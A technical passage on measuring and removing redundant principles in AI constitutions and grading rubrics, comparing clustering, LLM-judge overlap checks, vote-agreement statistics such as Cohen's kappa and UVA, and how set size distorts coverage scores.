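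This formula favours splitting common ideas over separating rare ones. Suppose that 90 candidates require detailed answers, 45 in each of two slightly different wordings whose centres are a distance $\delta$ apart. The pool also contains one rule about privacy and one about child safety, a distance $d$ apart. Grouping the two wordings together adds $22.5\,\delta^2$ to the total, while grouping the two rare rules together adds only $0.5\,d^2$. If *k* is too small to keep both pairs apart, k-means reaches a lower total by separating the wordings, even when the rare rules are six times as far apart as the wordings. Inverse Constitutional AI then keeps one random rule from each group, so the final set has two rules about detail and lacks one about either privacy or child safety.

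Paraphrases can remain in a principle set even after two rounds of clustering. Bell and colleagues generated a comparison list with Inverse Constitutional AI, setting *k* to 622, the number of groups their own method had found, and turning on the optional second round of clustering. The final ten principles still included "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" and "Provide detailed informative content about the topic".

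K-means can also group by the wrong feature. When Zhu and colleagues tried it on their comments about AI agents, it grouped them by task, though they mention this preliminary trial only in a footnote, without figures. This may happen less with principles, because most of them don't name a task. But in a set with rules for particular fields, k-means could group "admit uncertainty in medical answers" with a rule on patients' privacy rather than with "admit uncertainty in legal answers".

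### Hierarchical clustering

Hierarchical clustering doesn't need the number of groups in advance. Each principle starts as its own group, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are closer than a threshold. A principle that resembles no other stays by itself, which is why Bell and colleagues prefer this method to k-means for the principles they derive from annotators' reasons. Their argument is sound, but their comparison of the two finished lists doesn't test it, because the lists also drew on different source material.

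They use a threshold of 0.42 for the main clustering, and a "lower similarity threshold" of 0.3 for a later step that should merge only near-identical principles. Taken literally, this is backwards. If 0.3 were the minimum similarity for a merger, the later step would merge more principles than the first one did. A lower number merges fewer principles only if it is a maximum distance, so the two thresholds are almost certainly distances. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity:

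$$\text{distance}=1-\text{similarity},\qquad 1-0.42=0.58,\qquad 1-0.30=0.70$$

On this reading, Bell and colleagues merge principles with a similarity of at least 0.58 in the main step and 0.70 in the later one. Using 0.42 as the minimum similarity would merge many principles that they kept apart. Some programs instead measure straight-line distance between embeddings. For embeddings of length one, a straight-line distance of 0.42 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.91. But Bell and colleagues describe their grouping as based on cosine similarity, so the minimum in the main step is more likely 0.58.

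The threshold also depends on how the program measures the distance between groups, which is known as the linkage rule. Suppose "Keep answers short" is 0.25 from "Leave out unnecessary detail", which is 0.28 from "Leave out unrelated topics", while the first and third are 0.45 apart. (These distances are invented.) The first two merge under any common rule, but the third may or may not join them:

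| Linkage rule | Distance of the third principle from the group | Joins at 0.30 | Joins at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single (nearest member) | 0.28 | yes | yes |
| Average | 0.365 | no | yes |
| Complete (farthest member) | 0.45 | no | no |

Single linkage can build long chains in which each rule resembles the next but the first and last have little in common. Complete linkage avoids this but leaves more paraphrases unmerged. Bell and colleagues don't specify a linkage rule in the footnotes where they give their thresholds, so another team could use the same thresholds and get different groups.

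### Proportionally fair clustering

Bell and colleagues want to remove repetition from the PRISM survey's value statements without losing smaller groups of opinion. They use proportionally fair clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. The method selects *k* centres to represent *n* statements and assigns each statement to its nearest centre. The selection is fair if no group of at least *n/k* statements would all be closer to another possible centre than to their current ones. A perfectly fair selection doesn't always exist, so the result may be only approximately fair.

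Bell and colleagues allow at most one centre for every three statements, so three similar statements are enough for a centre. In the worked example, the two mentions of child safety would be one too few. The method counts statements rather than people, so one participant who expressed the same wish in three ways could also produce a centre.

They advise against this method for the reasons that annotators gave when comparing answers, because the prompts influenced which concerns came up.

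Proportional fairness applies to the groups, not to the finished list. After forming the groups, the program merges those that are extremely similar, ranks the rest by how close their members are to one another, removes further duplicates, and keeps five. A small group of nearly identical statements can therefore outrank a large group whose members describe fairness in many different ways.

### Grouping by a language model

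After trying k-means, Zhu and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, to group the behaviours. They instructed it to group only very similar behaviours, but not to restrict a group to one website or character. A user of an embedding model has no such control over which similarities count. Someone grouping principles could instruct the language model to ignore the field a rule applies to, or to keep rules about tone apart from rules about content.

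Zhu and colleagues also use the model to update an existing set. The model receives the current metrics and their definitions, which it must not change. It adds each new example to a metric that fits, or creates a new metric if none does. A developer who collects comments every month could use the same procedure to avoid adding last month's rules again in new words.

A language model that reads the whole list can recognise paraphrases with no words in common. But it may overlook items in a long list or group them differently on the next run, and it returns no similarity scores that an evaluator could use to make the grouping stricter. An evaluator can check the output by numbering the principles and confirming that each number appears in exactly one group. Running the model several times, with the list in a different order each time, shows which groups are stable.

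### Pairwise judgement and the 70% rule

The most fine-grained method has an LLM judge compare principles directly. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method while generating rubrics. A language model reads a task and eight sample answers, then writes a first list of criteria. Whenever more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model proposes two criteria that are more specific. The judge then compares each new criterion with the existing ones, and the program discards it if the judge finds substantial overlap with any of them.

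Under the prompt's definition, a new criterion substantially overlaps with an existing one if it has the same intent, if it is a narrower or broader version of the existing one, or if the existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning, so that using both would hardly change the scores. Differences in wording do not matter, and the prompt gives "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity" as an example of overlap. Minor qualifiers such as "clearly" do not make a criterion new.

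The 70% is the judge's estimate of how much meaning two sentences share, not a computed value, and another model might give the same pair 50% or 90%. The practical part of the definition is whether using both criteria would change the scores. An evaluator can test this by comparing the two criteria's verdicts.

A separate prompt checks for opposites, such as a criterion that requires something another forbids. It treats "maximize brevity" and "maximize elaboration" as a real conflict, but limits of 120 and 150 words as a difference of degree. This is a clear advantage over an embedding threshold, which cannot distinguish opposites from paraphrases.

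Shen and colleagues don't test what the overlap check contributes. One experiment varies how many criteria can be rejected before the program stops, but some of those criteria are rejected for reasons other than overlap. With all criteria weighted equally, the judge's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test with 350 pairs of answers, was 68.6%, 67.4%, 70.0% and 66.3% for limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so there is no clear trend. Another experiment varies the models that write the sample answers. Neither experiment includes a version without the overlap check.

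The published examples show that the check misses some duplicates. One final list has 30 criteria for a short email advertising a service that speeds up websites. Criteria 21 and 22 both require the email to mention better search rankings, and criteria 24 and 25 both require it to be tailored to the recipient's line of business.

Comparing every pair is practical for a finished set but takes many model calls for a large pool. Eight principles make 28 pairs, while the 400 candidates in Clifford and colleagues' experiments make 79,800. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026), a method for judging computer code, reduces the number of calls by checking all the new criteria of a round together, once for redundancy and once for conflicts. Another way is to use embeddings to find the most similar pairs and give the judge only those.

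### Broader, narrower and compound rules

Under Shen and colleagues' prompt, the judge rejects a proposed rule that is a narrower or broader version of an existing one, so the result depends on which comes first. Suppose a set already contains "admit uncertainty on medical questions" and the model proposes "admit uncertainty". The judge would reject the general rule. In the worked example, keeping only the medical version of P7 lowers strict concern coverage from 50% to 40%. In the opposite order, the judge would reject the medical version and no coverage would be lost.

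Another fault in the published pseudocode is that, taken literally, it removes every criterion that overlaps with any other, including both members of a pair. In the worked example, this would remove all four principles on accuracy and brevity and reduce mention-weighted coverage from 83% to 38%. The text makes clear that only the newer criterion should be removed, but a deduplication rule must specify which principle to keep to avoid losing coverage this way.

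An evaluator can avoid both problems by having the judge answer three questions about each pair of principles, A and B:

1. Would a chatbot that always follows A also follow B?
2. Would a chatbot that always follows B also follow A?
3. Can a single answer follow both?

If the answers to the first two questions are both yes, the principles are duplicates. If only the first answer is yes, A is the broader principle and should stay, perhaps with B as an example. If no response can follow both principles, they conflict, and a person should decide what to do.

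Compound principles need another step. The list that Bell and colleagues generated with their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, contains "Consistently offers factual and accurate information" and "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone". The second principle repeats the first and adds a rule about harm. Deleting the second would lose that rule, but keeping both would count accuracy twice.

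The evaluator can split the second principle into its two parts before comparing principles. If each of the other eight principles counts as one distinct meaning, the list has 11 parts and 10 distinct meanings, so the redundancy rate is 1 in 11, or 9%. Without the split, the rate would be either 0% or 10%, depending on whether the judge called the pair a duplicate.

Merging can also create compound principles. When Bell and colleagues had a model summarise all the members of a large group, some of the summaries became long lists of details, so they gave the model only the five members closest to the centre. This makes the summary shorter, but it may omit an unusual rule at the edge of the group.

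### The case for keeping near-duplicates

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately remove only exact duplicates in *Many Voices, One Reward*. A language model takes five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist) and in each one writes criteria for grading an answer, giving each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. The program combines the five lists and deletes any criterion whose text has already appeared.

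They give two reasons for not merging paraphrases. A model that decides which criteria are redundant may introduce its own biases, and a point that several roles raise independently may be important. Merging their criteria into one would reduce that point's influence on the score.

Fu and colleagues tested merging by having a language model consolidate the five lists. The table shows each version's percentage of correct answers on two tests of judging.

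| Model | RewardBench-2, merged | RewardBench-2, unmerged | JudgeBench, merged | JudgeBench, unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.2 | 51.2 | 47.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7 | 59.2 | 43.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.2 | 65.3 | 57.1 | 65.1 |

Two other models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, lost more than 12 points on both tests. Such consistent drops are unlikely to be due to chance, but merging duplicates may not have caused them. The prompt also required the model to delete both criteria in any contradictory pair and to return at most 20 criteria. Five roles produce three to seven criteria each, or 15 to 35 in total, so the limit could force the model to drop criteria that were not duplicates.

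An obvious reply to the second reason is that a weight can record importance. In Fu and colleagues' method, the score of an answer is

$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. If two duplicates with weights 3 and 2 always receive the same verdict, a single criterion with a weight of 5 gives every answer exactly the same score. Suppose the only other criterion has a weight of 3, and an answer meets the duplicates but not this one. It scores 5 out of 8, or 63%, before and after the merger.

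The consolidation prompt kept the highest weight among the duplicates instead of their sum. In this example, the merged criterion would have a weight of 3, and the answer would score 3 out of 6, or 50%. The experiment therefore doesn't test the reply, and a version that added the weights and changed nothing else might show no loss.

Fu and colleagues' procedure doesn't consistently preserve agreement between roles either. If two roles write the same criterion in identical words, the program deletes the second and ignores its weight, but if the wording differs slightly, it counts both. In one of their printed rubrics, two criteria, each with a weight of 3, require the answer to admit that the request is too broad. This requirement makes up 6 of the 25 points, but would make up 3 of 22 if the roles had used the same words.

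The number of duplicates is also a doubtful measure of importance, because five roles played by the same model don't provide five independent pieces of evidence. In the worked example, brevity has two principles and politeness only one, although people mentioned politeness more often. It would be better to base weights on the number of mentions or the number of people who made them.

A weight can't always replace a second wording of a rule. An LLM judge may give different verdicts on two wordings of the same rule, and keeping both can average out some of its errors. A constitution in plain text also has no obvious place for a weight. Constitutional AI picks a principle at random for each comparison, so a developer could make the more important principles more likely to be picked. If a model reads the whole list at once, the developer would have to describe the priorities in words and check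 whether the model follows them.

The dispute is over whether to delete duplicates, and an evaluator can count them either way. Merging duplicates while recording their original wordings, source items and combined weight keeps most of what Fu and colleagues want to protect, and lets another person undo the merger. Their concern about the model's bias remains, so a person should review the proposed mergers, at least for a set of a few dozen principles.

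### Setting a threshold from labelled pairs

Bell and colleagues say only that a threshold of 0.42 suited their experiments, and Wang and colleagues chose 0.8 after spot checks. A more dependable approach is to have people label a sample of pairs, then measure how well each threshold reproduces their decisions.

Suppose a pool has 60 candidate principles, which form 1,770 pairs. The evaluator sorts the pairs by similarity, and two people independently label the 200 most similar ones as "same rule" or "different rules". Opposite rules count as different, and so do broader and narrower versions of a rule, because merging them requires deciding which to keep. After discussing their disagreements, they agree on 40 duplicates.

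Precision is the share of merged pairs that are duplicates, and recall is the share of the 40 duplicates that the threshold finds. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Minimum similarity | Pairs merged | Duplicates among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 25 | 23 | 92% | 58% |
| 0.70 | 50 | 34 | 68% | 85% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 38 | 38% | 95% |

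No threshold in the table gives both high precision and high recall. For a principle set, precision usually matters more, because a wrong merger can remove the only rule on a concern, while an editor can still spot a leftover paraphrase. The evaluator could merge pairs above 0.80 automatically and have a person or an LLM judge read the 75 pairs between 0.60 and 0.80. Those pairs contain another 15 duplicates, and finding them all would raise recall to 95% without the 60 wrong mergers that a threshold of 0.60 would add.

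With 23 of 25 mergers correct, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 98%. As with principle sets, a fair test needs held-out data, so the evaluator should choose the threshold on one half of the labelled pairs and report its score on the other. Recall covers only duplicates among the 200 labelled pairs, and reading a sample of less similar pairs may reveal paraphrases that the embedding model placed far apart.

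Labelled pairs show how a threshold performs on pairs, but clustering can join principles that no one compared directly. If A matches B and B matches C, single linkage also puts A and C in the same group, so someone should read the largest groups in full after clustering. If the developer changes the embedding model, they can reuse the labels but must recalculate the similarities and choose the threshold again.

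## Finding principles that are worded differently but judge alike

Two principles can require different things and still lead to the same choices. For example, the shorter of two chatbot answers is often also the more direct one, so an LLM judge could pick the same answer under "Keep answers short" and "Get to the point in the first sentence" almost every time. Clustering principles by wording would miss this. To find it, an evaluator applies every principle to the same pairs of answers and compares the verdicts. Vote overlap is the degree to which the verdicts under two principles agree.

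As in Inverse Constitutional AI, an LLM judge votes on each pair of answers under each principle and may answer "not applicable". The evaluator records the verdicts in a table, with one row per pair and one column per principle, then compares the columns to find principles that judge alike. Eight principles and 500 pairs require 4,000 judgements. Comparing verdicts separates opposites from paraphrases, which comparing embeddings does not, because "Keep answers short" and "Give long answers" will lead to opposite verdicts on nearly every pair.

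"Not applicable" verdicts can inflate the measured overlap. Suppose a principle on privacy and one on child safety each apply to 2 of 100 pairs, and never to the same pair. Their verdicts match on the other 96 pairs, but only because neither principle applies to them. It is safer to calculate overlap only on pairs where both principles apply, and to publish the number of such pairs. In this example there are none, so the verdicts can't be used to determine whether the two principles overlap.

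### Correcting for chance agreement

Raw agreement is also misleading when most verdicts go the same way. Suppose answer A in every pair comes from a strong model and answer B from a weak one, and two principles each favour A 90% of the time. Even if their verdicts were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on 82% of the pairs:

$$0.9\times 0.9+0.1\times 0.1=0.82$$

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the principles actually agree on 90% of the pairs, the result is

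$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.44$$

An evaluator who saw the 90% agreement alone might delete one of the two principles as a duplicate, although a kappa of 0.44 indicates only moderate overlap.

*Autorubric* gives an example of the gap between raw agreement and kappa, though it compares two LLM judges applying the same grading criteria rather than two principles. The judges agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts, but kappa was only 0.53, which implies that they would agree about 54% of the time by chance.

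Kappa depends on which answer is labelled A. If the evaluator shuffles the answers so that the strong model's answer is A only half the time, each principle will favour A about 50% of the time. The principles still agree on 90% of the pairs, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.80. This higher figure includes the principles' shared preference for the strong model, which the lower figure removes. To remove the judge's default preference instead, the evaluator can label as A the answer the judge chooses with no principle in its prompt.

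Judges are also inconsistent. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments, repeated judgements by one model agreed on the better answer 81% of the time, so two copies of the same principle might agree no more often than that. The evaluator should therefore run each principle twice and use the agreement between the two runs as a baseline for its agreement with other principles.

### The remove-one test

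Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, define redundancy by its effect. Their guide is about grading rubrics, not principles for AI behaviour. It calls criteria redundant if they reward or penalise the same behaviour more than once, and gives annotators two tests:

- **Additional-signal test:** do the separate criteria provide different information about an answer, or do they award points for the same property again?
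- **Remove-one test:** if one criterion is removed, does anything change apart from the allocation of points?

One of the guide's examples is an essay rubric that gives 5 points each for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "writing is easy to understand". Without the last two, the rubric would still assess clarity, for 5 points instead of 15.

Under the guide's rules, a prerequisite is not a duplicate. A program has to compile before it can pass its tests, but "code compiles" and "passes tests" measure different things. Suppose 90 of 100 programs compile and 60 of those pass. The two criteria give the same verdict on 70 programs, and kappa is 0.29. If 88 of the 90 pass instead, the criteria agree on 98 programs and kappa is 0.90, so they would look like duplicates from the verdicts alone. Similarly, the principle "admit uncertainty" is a prerequisite for "explain what the uncertainty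 depends on".

The guide treats a criterion as redundant if another fully subsumes it. Subsumption is hard to distinguish from a prerequisite using the verdicts alone, because in both cases every answer that meets one criterion also meets the other. A person has to read both criteria and decide whether each assesses something the other doesn't.

To run the remove-one test, an evaluator can delete a principle, recalculate the set's decision on every pair of answers, and count the decisions that change. In the worked example, deleting either P1 or P2 should change few decisions because the other still requires accuracy, but deleting both would leave no principle that requires it. The evaluator should therefore delete one principle at a time and repeat the test on the smaller set. A principle that the others always outvote would also seem redundant, because deleting it changes no decisions,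 so the evaluator needs to check that another principle gives the same verdicts before permanently removing one.

Aich and colleagues damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight ways to test an automatic redundancy score. The score changed only when a language model added paraphrases of half the criteria. It compares the criteria with one another rather than comparing their verdicts on answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score would detect criteria that are worded differently but judge alike.

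### How *C3AI* selected principles by their verdicts

*C3AI* applies this idea to principles for AI behaviour. The researchers gathered 495 statements from Anthropic's original constitution, a set of "Good for Humanity" principles, a public consultation on AI rules, a psychological theory of human values, and descriptions of civil and toxic comments. They cut these to 185 by leaving out a constitution that other researchers had compiled from the consultation and keeping only the 20 public suggestions with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement. They did not test for redundancy when making this cut. A language model rewrote all 185 in the form "Choose the response that ...", and the researchers corrected about one in nine by hand.

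They then had Llama-3-8B apply each of the 185 principles to 1,800 conversations, each with two possible answers, one of which people had preferred. This produced 333,000 values, each 1 if the model's choice matched the human one and 0 if it did not. On average, 57.8% matched, and no single principle exceeded 62.5%, while guessing would give 50%. The prompt did not allow "not applicable", so the model had to apply a principle against sounding like a medical authority even to questions unrelated to health.

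The researchers used two techniques that psychologists developed to shorten questionnaires. Unique Variable Analysis (UVA) looks for redundant items, and Exploratory Graph Analysis (EGA) sorts items into groups. Both start from a network, which *Exploratory graph analysis* (Golino and Epskamp, 2017) builds from a table of answers. The procedure below uses principles in place of questionnaire items.

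1. The program calculates the correlation between every two principles' columns.
2. It estimates how strongly each two principles are still related after accounting for all the others. A technique called the graphical lasso sets weak links to zero. The program tries 100 settings and keeps the one with the best balance between fit and simplicity.
3. UVA measures how much each two principles share the same links, and flags pairs that score 0.25 or more.
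4. EGA finds groups of closely linked principles with an algorithm called walktrap, which simulates random walks through the network. A walk tends to stay within a densely linked group.
5. The program repeats the analysis on random resamples of the conversations, 500 times in this case. The researchers kept principles that fell into the same group in more than 90% of the runs.
6. They also required a loading above 0.25, meaning at least a moderate connection to the rest of the network.

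The measure in step 3 is weighted topological overlap. If $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between principles $i$ and $j$, and $k_i$ is the total strength of all of $i$'s links, the overlap is

$$\omega_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}+\sum_u a_{iu}a_{uj}}{\min(k_i,k_j)+1-|a_{ij}|}$$

Suppose two principles are linked at 0.3, and each is also linked at 0.2 to the same two other principles. The numerator is 0.3 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.38 and the denominator is 0.7 + 1 − 0.3 = 1.4, so the overlap is 0.27 and UVA flags the pair. If their other links led to different principles, the overlap would be 0.3 / 1.4, or 0.21, and UVA would not flag them.

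*C3AI* describes keeping non-redundant principles "(>.25)", which would keep the duplicates if taken literally. According to EGAnet's documentation, *Unique Variable Analysis*, the program treats overlap values of 0.25 or more as redundant, so the researchers presumably did the same. When set to remove duplicates automatically, the program keeps the item in each pair whose highest overlap with any other item is lower. In a larger group of duplicates, it keeps the item with the highest average overlap with the rest of the group.

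A flagged pair is only a candidate for deletion. *semanticfa* (2026), a program that runs a similar analysis of questionnaire wording, flags "I get upset easily" and "I get irritated easily", though someone could agree with only one.

UVA can also miss large groups of duplicates, because each link measures only what two principles share with each other and not with the rest. If *m* principles give nearly identical verdicts and have no links outside their group, each link has a strength of about 1/(*m* − 1), and so does their overlap. Three duplicates score 0.50 and five score 0.25, but six score 0.20, so UVA would not flag any of them. The graphical lasso usually weakens the links further. Developers should therefore remove obvious paraphrases before using UVA.

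### The six groups

EGA found six groups, or factors, in the 185 principles. The odds ratio in the table shows how well a group's principles predicted people's choices, where 1 is the same as guessing.

| Factor | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Harm minimization, reliability and balance | 1.58 |
| Nuance, respect and general human values | 1.70 |
| Human safety and existential risk minimization | 1.63 |
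| Diverse principles | 1.81 |
| AI neutrality, content caution and cultural sensitivity | 1.39 |
| Ethics, freedoms and rights | 1.86 |

Principles in the same factor are not necessarily duplicates. The first factor includes a principle that puts individual liberty above collective welfare and another that puts the common good above individual rights. An editor who kept only one principle per factor could therefore remove one side of a political disagreement without meaning to.

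After applying all the cut-offs, the researchers kept 14 of the 185 principles, including "Influence Maximization" and "Risk Embrace". The method selects principles for their statistical properties, so a person still has to check whether anyone would want an AI to follow them.

### Were the other 43 principles redundant?

For the training experiment, the researchers ran the selection again on only the 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution, using 300 conversations designed to test harmlessness. The selection kept 15 principles, or 26%. They then fine-tuned two copies of a Llama-3-8B model on 11,230 conversations, one with all 58 principles and the other with the 15. The starting model was the only other baseline.

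| Test | All 58 principles | Selected 15 | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety rules (higher is better) | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.447 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.420 | 0.390 | 0.560 |
| Handling requests for misuse (higher is better) | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.493 |
| General knowledge, MMLU (higher is better) | 0.660 | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| Mathematics, GSM8K (higher is better) | 0.492 | 0.484 | 0.460 |

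The smaller set did clearly better on the first test and about as well on the others. However, the experiment does not show that the 43 discarded principles were redundant.

Redundancy was only one of three reasons for discarding a principle. *An Experimental Study of Dimension Reduction Methods on Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that UVA removes variables only when two or more share a substantial amount of information. The other two filters can remove unique principles. A principle that resembles nothing else in the set may have few links to the others and therefore a low loading.

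Low stability may also mean that an item belongs to more than one group. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) used UVA and found no redundancy among eight questionnaire items, but five of them were less stable than the rest, perhaps for this reason. The 90% threshold in *C3AI* is stricter than the 70% in *Identifying key psychological characteristics among Chinese individuals with eating disorders*, so it may have removed principles that other researchers would keep. The published results do not show how many principles each filter removed.

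The selected principles also repeat each other. Four of the 15 favour the response "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive" to people from other cultures. One refers to a non-western audience, another to non-western traditions, a third to people with a non-western education or background, and the fourth to less industrialized, rich or capitalist nations. If these four count as having one meaning, the redundancy rate is 3 in 15, or 20%. Either Llama-3-8B gave them noticeably different verdicts, which would probably be noise given how similar the principles are, or the cut-off was too lenient.

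None of the 15 mentions privacy, children, medical advice or conspiracy theories, all of which appear in the full constitution. The tests in the table do not focus on these subjects, so good scores are weak evidence that the model can do without the principles that cover them.

Llama-3-8B used each of the 58 principles to compare the trained models' answers to 300 questions with the starting model's answers. Under the principle against sounding like a medical authority, it preferred the answers of the model trained on all 58 principles 62.0% of the time. It preferred the answers of the model trained on 15 principles, which did not include that one, 63.3% of the time. The model trained on 15 principles had apparently become just as cautious about medicine. Other principles may have made up for the missing one, or training on harmful requests may have made both models more cautious in general.

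However, both models did slightly worse than the starting model on average across the 58 principles, with win rates of 45.5% and 45.9%. Similar scores are poor evidence of redundancy if neither model learned most of the principles it was trained on.

The number of training examples per principle may also explain part of the result. If the researchers sampled principles evenly in both cases, they used each of the 15 for about 750 comparisons and each of the 58 for about 190. A model trained on 15 randomly selected principles would have had the same advantage, but the researchers did not train one. They also trained only one model per set, so chance may account for some of the differences.

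The selection rests on limited data. *C3AI* used only 300 conversations to analyse 58 principles, which form 1,653 pairs. Golino and Epskamp tested EGA on simulated yes-or-no answers with two or four groups and at most 40 items. When four groups were highly correlated, EGA found the right number of groups every time with 5,000 observations.

A direct test would be to train several models on random sets of 15 principles, and others on sets that lack only the principles UVA flagged. The test would also include questions about privacy, medicine and the other subjects missing from the smaller set. If the models trained without the flagged principles did as well on all the questions as a model trained on the full set, it would be reasonable to call those principles redundant.

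### Double counting in a majority vote

Duplicate principles give an idea extra weight, which can change the outcome of a majority vote. Suppose a model generates three principles on brevity ("Keep answers short", "Leave out unnecessary detail" and "Do not ramble") and only one on accuracy. If one answer is short but wrong and the other is longer but correct, the wrong answer wins by 3 to 1. If the developer merges the three brevity principles, the vote is tied at 1 to 1, and the developer has to decide whether brevity or accuracy matters more.

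Shen and colleagues illustrate double counting with a doctor who reads two blood tests, CRP and ESR, which both indicate inflammation. If both are high, the doctor should not treat them as independent evidence. In their work on grading rubrics, Shen and colleagues reduce the weight of correlated criteria instead of merging them. They estimate the covariances Σ between the criteria's verdicts, which requires no human labels, and set the weights to

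$$w=\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. They call these whitened weights.

In the brevity example, suppose the three principles have a correlation of 0.9 with one another and none with accuracy, and that all four vary equally. Accuracy keeps a weight of 1, and each brevity principle gets

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2\times 0.9}}\approx 0.60$$

Whitened weights limit double counting but do not eliminate it. The vote for the wrong answer is now 1.8 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, so brevity still wins. Even if the three principles always gave the same verdict, their combined weight would be √3, or about 1.7. Using the full inverse, $\Sigma^{-1}$, would reduce the ratio to 1.07 to 1, close to the result of merging.

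In Shen and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3% with whitened ones, though the test is so small that the gain may be due to chance. The gain on PPE, a set of 10,200 human preferences, is more convincing, with accuracy rising from 71.2% to 73.7%. Weights that a language model chose by its own judgement reached 72.4% on JudgeBench and 72.6% on PPE, so more than half of each gain was possible without measuring correlations.

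### When principles agree only on everyday cases

The biggest weakness of vote overlap is that it depends on the test cases. "Do what the user asks" and "Protect the user's interests" will usually favour the same answer when someone wants a recipe or a better opening for an email, but they may favour different answers when someone wants help sending their savings to a person they met online. If the test contains only recipes and emails, the two principles will look like duplicates, and deleting the second would remove the one that matters when the user's savings are at risk.

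Suppose the two principles disagree on 2 of every 1,000 everyday pairs. A random sample of 300 would contain no such disagreement 55% of the time:

$$0.998^{300}\approx 0.55$$

Choosing cases on purpose is more efficient than drawing a larger random sample, in which the judge's inconsistency would produce far more disagreements than the rare cases where the principles differ. *C3AI* used 50 cases written by its researchers to check the judge, because ordinary questions do not necessarily test a particular principle.

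An evaluator can do the same for every pair of principles with high overlap. Several people try to write cases in which one answer follows the first principle and violates the second, while the other answer does the reverse. If nobody can think of a realistic case, the principles are probably duplicates. If someone can, the judge should apply both principles to those cases before anyone deletes either principle. The list of concerns is a good source of ideas for cases, especially the rare and serious concerns such as dangerous help, manipulation and child safety.

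Written cases also help when two principles agree only because of the answers being compared. Longer answers often contain both more detail and more lists, so a principle favouring detail and one favouring lists may choose the same answers. To separate the two, the evaluator can rewrite an answer's list as a paragraph without changing the content. A judge applying the list principle should then prefer the original, while a judge applying the detail principle should have no reason to prefer either version.

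Evaluators should report results for serious cases separately. If two principles agree on 990 of 1,000 everyday pairs but only 20 of 50 serious ones, their combined agreement is 96%, which makes them look like near-duplicates. But their 40% agreement on serious cases is a strong reason to keep both.

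## How the size of the set changes its scores

Removing duplicates makes a set smaller, and size alone changes nearly every score described so far. Adding a principle cannot lower concern coverage, because the existing matches remain. In the worked example, eight principles cover five of the ten concerns. If the model wrote 42 more, coverage would stay at 50% or rise, however poor the new principles were. A set of 50 principles with 80% coverage may therefore be no better written than a set of eight with 50%.

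The redundancy rate also tends to rise with size, because a model that keeps writing principles from the same comments starts to repeat itself. Suppose it has 30 ideas and picks one at random for each principle. The expected number of distinct ideas among *n* principles is

$$30\left(1-\left(\tfrac{29}{30}\right)^n\right)$$

Ten principles would contain 8.6 distinct ideas on average, which is a redundancy rate of 14%. The rate would be 36% for 30 principles and 71% for 100, although the model and its ideas are the same in all three cases.

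### False matches accumulate

The LLM judge is also more likely to find a false match in a larger set. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 2% of non-matching pairs and its errors are independent. The chance that an uncovered concern appears covered by a set of *n* principles is then $1-0.98^n$. The last column of the table shows the coverage an evaluator would observe if the set really covered half the concerns and the judge recognised all of those.

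| Principles | Chance that an uncovered concern appears covered | Observed coverage when true coverage is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 59% |
| 50 | 64% | 82% |
| 100 | 87% | 93% |

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, found errors accumulating in this way in checklists for grading answers, rather than in principles for AI behaviour. An answer passes only if the judge passes it on every check, so wrong rejections accumulate. If each of ten checks independently fails 5% of correct answers, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of correct answers pass. Across 12 versions of their checklists for security reports, multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks predicted the overall pass rate to within two percentage points, so the errors were close to independent. Errors in matching may be less independent, because a judge that misreads one concern could repeat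 the mistake with many principles. False matches would then accumulate more slowly than in the table.

A fixed shortlist limits the problem. If the judge sees only the six principles nearest to each concern, the chance of a false match is $1-0.98^6$, or 11%, for any set larger than six. But the six nearest of 100 principles will usually resemble the concern more closely than the six nearest of ten, which makes them harder to reject. If the judge's error rate on these closer pairs were 5% instead of 2%, the chance of a false match would be 26%, as in the earlier example. Duplicates are also more likely to fill the shortlist of a large set and push out the one principle that matches.

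Correcting for judge error therefore requires measuring error rates separately at each set size. Decoy concerns, which nobody raised, are an easy way to check for false matches. If 3 of 20 decoys are matched to a principle in the small set and 12 of 20 in the large one, much of the large set's lead in coverage probably comes from false matches.

For unsupported principles, the number of concerns matters instead. With the same 2% error rate, an unsupported principle has an 18% chance of appearing supported when the judge compares it with ten concerns, and an 87% chance with 100. Two evaluators who divide the same comments more or less finely could therefore report very different shares of unsupported principles.

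### Average similarity hides duplicates

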